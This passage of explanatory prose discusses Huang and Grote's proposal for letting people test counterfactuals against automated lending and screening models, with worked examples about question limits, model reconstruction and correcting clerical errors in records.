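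Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could then ask about the personality test, and the employer couldn't hide the answer by giving a different true explanation. Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the law, the subject and some statistics, because people may not realise which facts about themselves matter.

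The limit on questions is there partly to stop people from reconstructing the model. For the lender's formula, it would have to be very tight if the answers included probabilities. An applicant could get the score back from each probability:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Asking about a person with none of the three features gives -2. Asking about each feature on its own gives the three weights, so four questions reveal the whole formula. If the lender answers only "approved" or "refused", eight questions cover every kind of applicant but don't reveal the weights. A real model has far more inputs and is harder to copy, but finding a fault in it also takes more questions.

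Huang and Grote admit that all this costs money, may expose business secrets and could help people with more resources to game the system. They still prefer it to leaving everything to independent inspectors, which would take control away from the individual. Their approach is reasonable for discrimination and for unusual cases like Yaojun's, but it is a slow way to find a clerical error.

In Huang and Grote's example of such an error, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records give the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would help her only if it happened to include that ratio, and she might use up her questions on something else. Huang and Grote recommend asking her to confirm the record, then running the application again if anything was wrong. The refused borrower could likewise check a list of the three inputs, and would know at once if the missed payment was somebody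 else's.
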